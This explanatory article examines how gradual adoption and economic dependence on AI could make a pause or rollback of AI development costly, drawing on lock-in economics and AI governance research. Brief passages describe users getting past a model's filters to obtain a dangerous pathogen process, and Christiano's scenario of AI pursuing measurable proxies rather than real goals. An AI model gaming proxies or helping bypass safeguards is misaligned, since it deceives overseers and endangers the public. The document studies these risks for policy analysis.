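# Economic Dependence on AI as an Obstacle to Pausing Its Development

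## What gradual takeoff, entrenchment and a pause mean

Economic dependence on artificial intelligence is the reliance of firms, public services and governments on AI systems for work they would struggle to do without them. Some researchers regard it as an obstacle to halting AI development. They argue that if AI improves gradually, people will build it into hospitals, banks, power grids and armies for years before anyone understands its dangers well, so evidence of danger will arrive when stopping has become most expensive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It argues that as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, the "most salient costs" of restraint grow, even where the risks of carrying on are larger.

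A hospital might adopt an AI model to draft discharge letters, with a clerk checking each one. Four years later, the model might also sort incoming patients by urgency, check prescriptions and plan the use of beds. By then the hospital might have stopped hiring clerks and let the license on its old scheduling software lapse, and its junior doctors might never have worked without the model. If the developer then learned that outsiders could trick the same model into explaining how to make a dangerous virus, withdrawing it would mostly protect other people, but would severely disrupt a hospital where nothing had gone wrong.

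*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to handling incidents with advanced AI, describes a similar scenario from the developer's side. Users of a fictional company's model get past its filters and obtain a process for developing airborne rabies. The company withdraws the model from every customer, and customers whose work is critical to safety switch to less capable systems or human operators. They can switch only if they still have fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills and older systems to do the work without AI.

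A technology is entrenched when so many people and systems rely on it that removing it is very costly. Entrenchment is a matter of degree, and it is separate from whether anyone can physically switch the technology off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that the ability to stop a system can coexist with strong pressure to keep it running, and that fallback systems and retained expertise lower the cost of stopping. Entrenchment also differs from the risk that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes, in which incremental AI progress erodes human influence over the economy, culture and the state. A society could keep full authority over its AI systems and still find them too expensive to give up. The general pattern is older than AI, and scholars of technology call it the Collingridge dilemma.

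### Gradual and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the process by which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. In a gradual takeoff, AI improves from today's level to far beyond human ability over years, and people widely use the systems developed along the way. In a fast takeoff, this improvement takes days or even hours, perhaps because an AI system becomes good at improving itself, and people have little chance to use the intermediate versions.

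Writers draw the line between fast and slow takeoff in different places. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, counted minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. A takeoff could therefore be slow by Christiano's test and still be the largest economic upheaval on record. His definition is more useful for thinking about dependence, because AI could hardly double world output in four years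 unless firms were using it almost everywhere.

Speed is also different from smoothness. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety center, defines progress as continuous when each model improves on the last by a predictable amount, however quickly the models follow one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimeter away.

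A takeoff can also change speed partway. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) predicted that even a transition that started slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages, because AI would speed up its own development. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, wrote that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress "within the next few years", and described an economy already starting to reshape itself around AI. Years of adoption followed by a sudden acceleration would pose both the problem of entrenchment from a gradual takeoff and the problem of short notice from a fast one.

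### Why a gradual takeoff looked safer

Many people who worry about advanced AI have nonetheless preferred a gradual takeoff, and for good reasons. OpenAI argued in its 2023 plan that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay by two outsiders who did not fully accept OpenAI's view, reconstructs this reasoning around the central claim that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it. Legislators tend to respond to problems they can see, safety researchers learn more from experiments on powerful systems than from reasoning about imagined ones, and the public learns to live with AI by using it.

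Gradual progress also leaves room to correct mistakes. When users find a way around a language model's safeguards today, the developer can fix the flaw in the next version. In a fast takeoff, CeSIA warns, developers might have to fix every such flaw in advance, because a system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready. If each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the one before, researchers can also use the older generation to help check the newer. OpenAI built its release policy on this reasoning. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's explanation that it once withheld its early model GPT-2 out of caution, but now prefers to release systems in sequence and learn from each.

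How to prepare depends on the expected speed of takeoff. If one team might build a decisive system within days, its technical choices matter most. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that the slower the takeoff, the more effort should go into the capacity to steer governments and companies.

The case for gradualism therefore depends heavily on institutions, above all in its last step. In that step, a warning sign such as an incident or a test result provides evidence that AI systems are more dangerous than people had assumed, and the leading developers agree to slow down before they release anything truly dangerous. Entrenchment threatens this step in particular, because a warning does little good if people depend on AI too much to act on it. One commenter on the *Short timelines* essay suggested that an early arrival of AGI might be safer, because society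 would have integrated less AI into its homes and its military. Another objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since the speed depends mostly on the technology. If that is right, dependence is a hazard to plan for whichever path people prefer.

### Training, inference and the three kinds of halt

"Pausing AI" can mean several measures with very different costs. To tell them apart, it helps to know how developers make a model and how customers use it.

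Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a vast body of examples. Inference is running a trained model to do work, such as writing a discharge letter for the hospital. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. According to Barnett, a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train, but a cluster of only a few chips can then run it. Stopping a large training run therefore means finding a few enormous data centers, while stopping inference could mean policing a great many small ones.

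A halt, as a general word, covers three measures.

| Halt | What stops | What happens at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | The training of more capable models | The model works as before, and no better one is on the way |
| Release freeze | The introduction of newly trained models | The model works as before, while a better one exists at the developer |
| Rollback | The use of systems already in service, or of their newest versions | Staff or older software must take over the work |

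In 2023, OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, decide that a model is safe to release, or withdraw a model from use.

A training pause first hurts developers and the investors who paid for chips and data centers expecting better models. Everyone else loses only future improvements, though that loss may be large if, for example, a medicine goes undiscovered. The scope of such a pause needs careful definition, because existing models would go on improving if it left out post-training, the further adjustment of a model after its main training run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats limits on training, inference and post-training as separate capacities that a government might need.

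Under a release freeze, the developer has already paid for the training and cannot earn the money back. Customers keep using the existing models, including any flaws the new model would have fixed. A freeze can also apply to the developer's own staff. OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a new model designed for long-running tasks after a series of incidents, and rebuilt the safeguards around it.

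Rollback hurts users directly. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model can break the applications customers have built on it, and that in some industries this could cause loss of life or serious economic harm. A shutdown also hurts the developer's reputation and revenue, and may drive customers to a less cautious competitor. For these reasons, the researchers recommend milder steps, such as blocking particular users, switching off particular features or limiting how often customers can query the model. In one of their scenarios, the company limits queries for everyone except customers like emergency services and energy companies. Rollback causes little disruption when it comes early. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either.

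Much of the dispute about dependence comes from confusing these measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, warns that once AI is part of power grids, communications and finance, people may be unable to shut it down without disrupting civilization. It also cites a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to build in a means of full shutdown and to consider the harm a shutdown might do to critical infrastructure. Both points concern rollback, and neither shows that a training pause would cause blackouts.

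Advocates of a halt differ on its scope. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, defines a "Halt" as a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems. The regime in Barnett's paper forbids training above a set amount of computation but permits inference on existing models, as long as none is catastrophically dangerous. The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers stopping deployment a far harder coordination problem than pausing development. The most prominent recent appeals concern development. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

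The kind of halt needed depends on when the warning sign appears. If researchers find the danger in a model still in training, they can stop the run without affecting the hospital. If they find it in a model that thousands of organizations already use, pausing training won't stop those organizations from using it. Barnett and colleagues likewise argue that once dangerous systems exist, governments have to concentrate on inference, and limits on training matter less. A late warning therefore pushes governments from halting training, which disrupts users least, toward shutting down models in use, which disrupts them most.

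### Four positions and where they part

Four positions compete over what dependence means for a halt:

- **The entrenchment argument:** gradual adoption raises the cost of a halt over time, so that people are least able to stop when the warning signs appear.
- **The separation reply:** developers can stop training new models while existing ones keep running, so reliance on today's AI need not stand in the way of a pause.
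- **The funding reply:** widespread use brings in the money, experience and public attention that make AI safer, so dependence does more good than harm.
- **The value view:** a pause costs more as AI spreads because AI has become more valuable, and a higher cost of that kind is a sound reason to hesitate.

Supporters of these positions can agree on a good deal. Someone who holds the value view may accept every factual claim in the entrenchment argument and object only to calling the result an obstacle. They part on the following questions:

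- Do AI's usefulness and its danger come from the same capabilities? If so, people will come to rely on the very systems that a halt would have to reach, and the separation reply loses much of its force.
- What would each kind of halt cost now, and who would pay? A training pause that users barely noticed would favor the separation reply.
- What did governments do about earlier technologies that people relied on? Japan and Germany shut down nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident, while social media had billions of users before its harms were widely known.
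- Does the AI industry's money shape policy? Companies and investors could block a training pause even if it cost users almost nothing.
- Do conditional commitments hold? These are promises, made in advance, to halt if a stated condition comes about. If developers and governments keep them under pressure, a society can settle the terms of a halt while stopping is still cheap.

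## Why widely used technologies become hard to replace

The entrenchment argument about AI is a version of what David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, called the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they can see the harms, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

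Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in gasoline. Today the harms are well known but hard to remove. Collingridge's explanation, as summarized in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), was that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, adds a political reason: by the time regulators act, companies and users have an interest in keeping the technology.

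Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised favoring technologies whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct cheaply. These usually have low fixed costs and consist of many small units instead of a few huge ones. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of what might go wrong. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out what monitoring exhaust fumes would cost or whether it was worth the money. Croy also thinks Collingridge's dilemma separates ignorance from knowledge too sharply, since forecasts about the electric car in 1990 were far better than forecasts about the car in 1908. AI also falls between ignorance and knowledge, since in 2023 its developers were already discussing when to stop a training run.

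Governments have controlled technologies better since 1980 than the dilemma would suggest. Parson reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments often succeeded in gaining control, though late. They did best where they already understood how the harm came about, as with exhaust fumes, or where a few expert organizations ran the whole system, as in aviation. They struggled where scientists discovered a new kind of harm from something already in wide use, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They also struggled with broad, loosely defined technologies, which Parson says include AI.

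These successes offer limited reassurance about AI for two reasons. Regulators made car exhaust cleaner but left cars on the road, so that case doesn't show how disruptive removing a technology would be. Parson also warns that regulation that catches up late counts as a success only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

Collingridge described how technologies become rigid, and the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this rigidity can result from a series of sensible individual choices. Arthur studied path dependence, in which earlier choices shape which later choices are available or cheap. Lock-in is path dependence so strong that switching away is prohibitively costly. The best-known version of his model appears in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). He had already worked through its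 mathematics in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983).

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in an unpredictable order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer's old equipment has worn out, so each must choose A or B on arrival and then keep it. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it, because experience leads to better versions.

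Take a buyer who prefers B. Let *a* be what A would be worth to this buyer if nobody else used it, *b* the same for B, and *s* the value that each extra user adds. If A has *n* users and B has *m*, then A is worth *a + sn* and B is worth *b + sm*. The buyer will choose A, despite preferring B, once

*n − m > (b − a) / s*

The left side is A's lead in users, and the right side is the strength of the preference for B divided by the gain per extra user. If the preference is worth 10 and each user adds 0.5, the tipping point is a lead of 20. The table shows the choice when *a* is 20 and *b* is 30.

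| Users of A | Users of B | A's lead | Worth of A | Worth of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 35 | B |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 32.5 | 37.5 | B |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | Either |
| 41 | 20 | 21 | 40.5 | 40 | A |

Once A's lead passes 20, both kinds of buyer choose A, so every purchase adds to its lead and B never gains another user. The same happens in reverse if B gets far enough ahead.

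Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each buyer, like a running tally of coin tosses, and must eventually cross one of the two limits. If both groups feel equally strongly, each technology has an even chance of winning, and lock-in takes a little over 400 purchases on average. If the people who prefer A prefer it by only 5 instead of 10, B can win them over with a lead of 10, and A's chance of winning falls to one in three. Someone who knew every buyer's preferences could calculate these odds but not predict the winner.

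In the model, reversal also becomes more expensive as A's lead grows. When A leads by 22, it is worth only 1 more than B to a buyer who prefers B, so a subsidy just above 1 would win that buyer back, but when A leads by 200, the subsidy would have to exceed 90. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive a technology after lock-in, while large ones risk driving out the technology that had won. The entrenchment argument has the same basic structure, in which nobody decides to become dependent, but each purchase makes sense to the buyer and makes reversal more expensive.

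Lock-in isn't inevitable, even in theory. Some technologies become more expensive as they spread. Hydropower does, because the best dam sites are used first. When two such technologies compete, buyers shift toward the less widely used one, and the two share the market. Competing technologies may also share the market if the gains from extra users eventually run out.

### Skills, institutions and politics

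Arthur's model does little to explain why people stay with a technology after they have chosen it. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, studied this question using the typewriter keyboard. The QWERTY layout was designed partly to stop the type bars of an early machine from jamming. That machine soon disappeared, but the layout survived. According to David's explanation, as recounted in Puffert's survey *Path Dependence*, typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn the layout.

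David identified three conditions that together produce lock-in. The parts of the system have to fit one another, as a typist's skills must fit the keyboard. Each additional user makes the common standard more useful. And people can't easily recover what they have invested in machines or training. The last condition matters most for AI, because it extends lock-in from equipment to skills. A typist who has spent months learning one keyboard would lose some of the value of that training by switching, even if the new machine were free.

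Although QWERTY is good evidence that early choices persist, it is poor evidence that they do great damage. David repeated a claim that typists who switched to the rival Dvorak keyboard would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis traced such claims to dubious experiments and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimated about 10 percent. Puffert accepts that switching would probably cost more than it gained.

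British coal wagons are better evidence that keeping an old technology can do damage. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in wagons far smaller than they needed to be. Puffert reports research by the historian Peter Scott, who found that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. The railways kept the old wagons partly because collieries and other firms owned many of them, and regulations required the railways either to carry these wagons at set rates or to compensate their owners. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the fleet. Larger wagons came only after the government nationalized both the railways and the mines. Much of the cost of change came from property rights and regulations, which the government could alter, rather than from the wagons themselves.

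In 2000 Gregory Unruh, an energy and environment researcher, described "carbon lock-in", arguing that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them had grown up together and now support each other. These institutions include regulators, technical standards, professions and public budgets. For instance, a fuel tax that pays for roads gives the agency that builds them a reason to welcome more driving. A cleaner technology must therefore displace these institutions as well as the machines.

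The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in the same year that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets. A firm can make money by offering customers something better, but politics has no comparable reward for replacing a bad policy. Politicians facing an election have little reason to impose burdens now for benefits that will arrive after they leave office. Lawmakers often design rules to be difficult to change, and groups that benefit from a policy can use their gains to defend it.

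In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) applies this research to AI and finds that workers and companies whose income depends on AI could form a bloc to defend it, while people who lose jobs or independence to AI could organize against it. Arthur's model doesn't include such opposition, because in it, every new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. If a backlash grows along with adoption, political lock-in may be weaker than economic lock-in.

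### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis make the strongest criticism of this literature in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that early choices persist, but doubt that markets often stay with a technology known to be worse, because buyers can look ahead and sellers can profit by helping them do so.

In a second example of Arthur's, everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 0.1 with each user, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3. B overtakes A at 30 users. But if buyers consider only the present, each one chooses A and B never gains any users. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that someone who owned B could sell it cheaply at first and raise the price later. In this example, the discount would have to last for only about 20 buyers, because B would then be worth 10 to the next buyer, as much as an unused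 A. A market would settle on the worse technology only if somebody knew that B was better and still failed to profit from it.

They distinguish three degrees of path dependence to separate harmless cases from real failures, and explain them using VHS and Beta, two rival video-recorder formats of the 1970s. The table gives their hypothetical versions of that contest and an equivalent for AI.

| Degree | Video recorders | Reliance on AI |
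|---|---|---|
| First: the choice persists and does no harm | The formats were equally good, and chance favored VHS | AI becomes indispensable and proves safe |
| Second: the choice looks wrong only in the light of later information | Beta turned out to be better after VHS had won | AI becomes indispensable, and dangers that nobody could have known about then emerge |
| Third: people could have known of a better option and had the means to take it, but did not | Most buyers preferred Beta, but none knew that the others did too | People had good reason to take a precaution against dependence, and did not |

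Liebowitz and Margolis argue that VHS won the real contest because it was better for most buyers. Its larger cassette could record for longer, enough for a whole film or football game. They maintain that nobody has found a convincing case of third-degree path dependence. Puffert replies that David and Arthur were mostly describing situations in which people could not see ahead, and that their arguments never depended on the third degree. He considers the coal wagons a possible example of it, but only if the gains from replacing them would have exceeded the cost of changing the law.

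The basic entrenchment argument needs only second-degree path dependence, in which people adopt AI for good reasons, learn of a danger later, and then find the decision costly to reverse. Liebowitz and Margolis regard such cases as commonplace, so their critique doesn't refute this claim. They add that such an outcome isn't inefficient in any meaningful sense, because nobody could have chosen better with the information available. The argument therefore predicts that people will regret adopting AI, but it doesn't by itself show that they made a mistake.

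Anyone who wants governments or companies to act now must claim more. The managers of the hospital described earlier can know that some fault might force them to withdraw its AI model, even though they can't know that outsiders will trick it into explaining how to make a virus. If keeping a few trained clerks costs less than the loss they should expect from a sudden withdrawal, then dismissing all the clerks is a third-degree error. Showing this requires estimating how likely a withdrawal is and how much damage it would do. Croy demanded the same kind of prediction from Collingridge, and economists' models of how fast to adopt a risky technology try to provide it.

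When the warning comes, the hospital already relies on AI, whether or not it should have, and people must make another choice about whether to stop using it. Carrying on is the right decision if stopping would do more harm than good, however much people regret how they got there. But if they carry on when stopping would do more good than harm, they are making a third-degree error. In Barnett's version of the argument, people make this error, which is a stronger claim.

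The coal wagons suggest how that could happen. Society would have gained from replacing them, but the railways would have paid for the change and collected too little of the benefit. Something similar could happen with AI, because the hospital would bear the cost of withdrawing the model, while most of the people protected by the withdrawal would be strangers. The remedy Liebowitz and Margolis propose would not help much here. A seller can profit from steering buyers toward a technology that serves them better, but earns nothing from protecting strangers unless the law or an insurer makes doing so profitable.

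### From one variety to a whole technology

Most of this research examines why one variety of a technology beats another. Typists choosing between QWERTY and Dvorak were going to use a keyboard either way, and buyers in Arthur's model must choose technology A or B because their old equipment has worn out. Arthur set aside the more ordinary case in which a new and superior technology displaces an old and inferior one. The entrenchment argument concerns that case, with AI replacing clerks and older software.

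Chance may decide which AI company comes to dominate, but AI as a whole doesn't need early luck to spread if it does the work better or more cheaply than what it replaces. The proof that markets can settle on the worse of two new technologies is therefore weak evidence about whether societies rely too much on AI. The explanation of why a technology is hard to abandon still applies: people have trained to use it, other equipment has to work with it, and laws and budgets are based on its use.

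The difference also affects which remedies work. If the hospital can replace one company's model with another's in an afternoon, it can bargain over prices, survive its supplier's bankruptcy, and withdraw a model that has a fault the others don't share. But it still can't manage without AI, because the clerks have gone. If the warning concerns an ability that all the leading models share, switching among them won't help, though an older and weaker model might. Easy switching could even deepen the hospital's reliance on AI, because managers who no longer fear the failure of any one supplier have less reason to keep staff who could do the work themselves.

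Collingridge, by contrast, wrote about whole technologies. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his warning that a technology is often woven into the entire "social fabric" before people discover its harms. Genus and Stirling describe one of his examples, in which electricity planners feared shortages more than waste and so built enough power stations to meet a generous forecast of demand. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more, which made the forecast look correct. Preparing for dependence had helped to create it, a process Collingridge called the hedging circle.

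In pest control, the spread of one method can ruin the alternative. Puffert describes research by Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby on farmers who can either spray chemicals or rely partly on insects that eat the pests. Spray drifting from neighboring fields often makes the second method impossible, so a farmer surrounded by sprayers can't easily give up chemicals unless the neighbors do too. In Arthur's model, B falls behind but never gets worse. Fallback capacity for AI would be more like the insects. If hospitals stop hiring clerks and junior doctors never learn to work unaided, the alternative deteriorates as AI spreads, and the difficulty of going back grows faster than the model predicts.

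AI may create less lock-in than older technologies in one respect, because a hospital that rents its model by the month has little equipment of its own to write off. Puffert calls the durability of equipment the least interesting source of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. But renting may not prevent lock-in, because a standard can outlast the equipment built to it. None of the original railway track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still in use, but the distance between the rails has persisted because each new piece had to fit the existing ones. Spain still uses a different gauge from France, and an estimated cost of 5 billion dollars has deterred it from converting. Organizations also replace their staff one at a time, so a new nurse or administrator at the hospital learns the routines already in place, including the steps that depend on an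 AI model to do the rest.

A shock can lead people to abandon a technology they are locked into. Farmers have sometimes changed their pest control methods when a new pest arrived or when existing pests became resistant to the chemicals. A serious warning sign could likewise lead people to abandon an AI system. But the farmers had another method to turn to, and a hospital that relied on AI would have one only if it had kept the ability to operate without the system.

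## The case that gradual adoption makes a pause harder

One hospital that can't work without AI is a local problem, but if most organizations are in the same position, the whole country will find a halt hard to bear. People who make the entrenchment argument expect this to come about through a chain of steps:

1. Useful AI systems spread before anyone understands their dangers well.
2. The more people rely on these systems, the more it costs to remove them.
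3. Serious warnings come late, from systems that are already capable and in wide use.
4. Decision-makers give more weight to visible present costs than to uncertain future harm.
5. A halt therefore comes too late, or not at all.

*Takeover Not Required*, a MIRI essay that gives its author's personal views rather than the institute's, comes closest to making the whole argument. It argues that the system most able to threaten humanity will be the most powerful one, which will also do the widest range of jobs best. People will connect such a system to anything that makes money or saves lives. The dangerous system will therefore probably already be running much of the economy, because people willingly gave it the work.

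The essay also explains why going back gets harder the better an AI system works. Suppose a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Anyone who then proposes removing the AI is proposing to let 100 patients die each week whom the hospital could have saved, even though everyone accepted the lower rate a few years earlier.

The essay gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The essay concludes that "we can just shut it down" is a "fabricated option", a choice that is physically possible but that nobody should expect people to make. The episode shows how much Americans already relied on electricity, but it is weak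 evidence of what they would have done if they had faced a grave danger, because a tribute to an inventor is a poor reason to risk lives.

### How dependence grows

Organizations can lose the ability to work without AI before it has replaced anyone. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training people for a task, and people stop learning it, because they expect AI to take it over. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. The staff who remain may also be less able to step in than their managers assume. Workers who only supervise a system get out of practice and lose the awareness they would need to spot a fault or take over, according to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a classification of the risks of working with AI. In a study described in Communications of the ACM, doctors who routinely used AI in colonoscopies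 found fewer precancerous lesions once they had to work without it.

In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "AI lock-in" for this loss of skill and the vulnerability that follows when AI becomes unavailable. Their term is broader than Arthur's lock-in. They worry mainly about losing AI involuntarily, through service failures or geopolitical conflict, and they argue that the problem is already emerging for individuals, societies and nations. Preparing for such a loss would also make a deliberate halt easier, because a country that could cope with a hostile power cutting off its AI could also cope with choosing to roll it back.

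Investment also makes companies depend on further AI progress. Barnett points out that companies are building data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving. A company that borrows money to build one for next year's models may struggle to repay the loan if those models never arrive, even though every existing model still works. Firms also design new processes around AI from the start, much as architects assume that a building will have electricity, so these processes have no older version to restore.

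AI systems can also come to depend on one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI to begin with emails and office administration, and later to supervise whole departments and supply chains. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.) They expect that once AI sets the pace of business, other firms will need it to keep up, and that eventually nobody will be able to remove it from essential infrastructure and markets without risking their collapse. They call this "irreversible entanglement". The hospital could keep all its clerks and still be unable to stop using AI, if its insurer and suppliers had come to expect replies within seconds.

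Power and water systems already have a mild form of this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues note that operators of these systems sometimes leave software unrepaired for years or even decades, because the system must run without interruption or has to work with an old program. They use this to explain why attackers have an advantage, but it also applies to a halt. An operator who can't stop a system long enough to update it would have much more trouble removing it. Shared models would add to the difficulty. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if essential institutions rely on the same models, their failures may coincide. A hospital in trouble normally sends patients to its neighbors, but rolling back a shared model would disrupt the neighbors too.

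Competition discourages anyone from stopping alone. *Takeover Not Required* describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI for choosing trades. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows the AI blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns far more. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces face the same pressure, since a country that removed AI from its military would be weaker than its rivals. They also doubt that the major powers would keep a promise to pause once tests revealed dangerous abilities, because militaries want abilities such as hacking. Even a government that had hardly adopted AI might refuse to stop for fear of a rival, but dependence makes stopping harder because the country may also have to give up services its people use every day.

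Finally, Jedlička expects people whose income depends on AI to form a bloc that defends it, and they would have a reason to oppose a halt whatever the danger. Barnett adds to this bloc people who value AI for other reasons, such as companionship, though he thinks job losses and misuse could turn others against it. Governments might also oppose a halt. If AI comes to produce much of a country's output, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, taxes on AI profits will replace many of the taxes on wages, and a halt would cut the government's revenue.

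### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to a point where people may no longer be able to order a halt. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the officials and soldiers can refuse orders. The need for people's labor may give them more influence than obvious means such as votes and boycotts, and that need shrinks as AI does more of the work. The researchers compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and so have less reason to listen to them.

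They also explain why noticing the problem may not lead anyone to stop it. Citizens who lost their jobs to AI might ask the state to redistribute the profits. They would then depend on the state for their income while the state came to depend less on them. Companies that profit from AI could spend some of their gains influencing law and public opinion, and so gain still more.

Paul Christiano had described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI to be better at pursuing goals people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals they care about, such as reducing actual crime. People would grow richer for a while, and thoughtful observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong, so there might never be a moment when everyone recognized that something was. Some states might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind the others. Christiano also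 feared a sudden collapse in which many automated systems failed together. He thought guarding against this might require a large and very expensive effort to reduce society's dependence on such systems.

These predictions go well beyond the entrenchment argument, so a skeptic can reject them without rejecting the argument itself. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI doesn't prove a permanent loss of control, because people may keep the authority to take those decisions back and the means to replace the systems.

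### How hard dependence is to reverse

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can operate without people |
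| Difficult | Losing track of existing AI chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; **societal dependence and public support**; geopolitical change |
| Possible | Evasion of chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, but the difference between "difficult" and "almost impossible" makes sense. A society willing to pay can train new clerks and rebuild old software, but it can't make researchers everywhere forget a better training method. Barnett also says nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

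According to Barnett, dependence doesn't directly cause any of the other developments, but it worsens the effects of three: the development of dangerous models, their release, and the influence of AI companies. Barnett adds that company influence in turn worsens dependence. Dependence could therefore do permanent damage indirectly. If a country needed two years to regain the ability to manage without AI, a developer could use that time to train or release a model that nobody could recall.

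### Why decision-makers might not act

A calculation shows how much of the argument depends on officials being short-sighted. Suppose a warning implies a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000, and a halt would prevent it. The expected loss is 100, so a halt is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If officials give uncertain future harm half the weight of present costs, they will act as if the expected loss were 50.

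| When the warning comes | Cost of a halt | Is a halt worthwhile? | Do officials order it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before wide adoption | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| After wide adoption | 70 | Yes | No |
| After deep dependence | 150 | No | No |

Short-sightedness changes the outcome only when the halt costs 70. At 150, even impartial officials would carry on, so a halt may never come. Society would then face an expected loss of 100 that it could have avoided at a cost of 30 if the warning had come sooner. Barnett's claim that carrying on would be a mistake therefore holds only while a halt costs less than the expected loss. The expected loss could even exceed the cost of a halt by a growing amount over time, if the danger from AI grows faster than people's dependence on it.

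Officials may neglect an uncertain danger for several reasons. *Takeover Not Required* predicts that some reasonable-sounding experts will always say that one more step is safe and point to its benefits. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and have good reason to remove it, contrary to the common view that governments simply pay attention to the wrong things. If so, telling officials to take the long view won't help much, because the institutions will have saved money by removing the people who might have warned of the danger.

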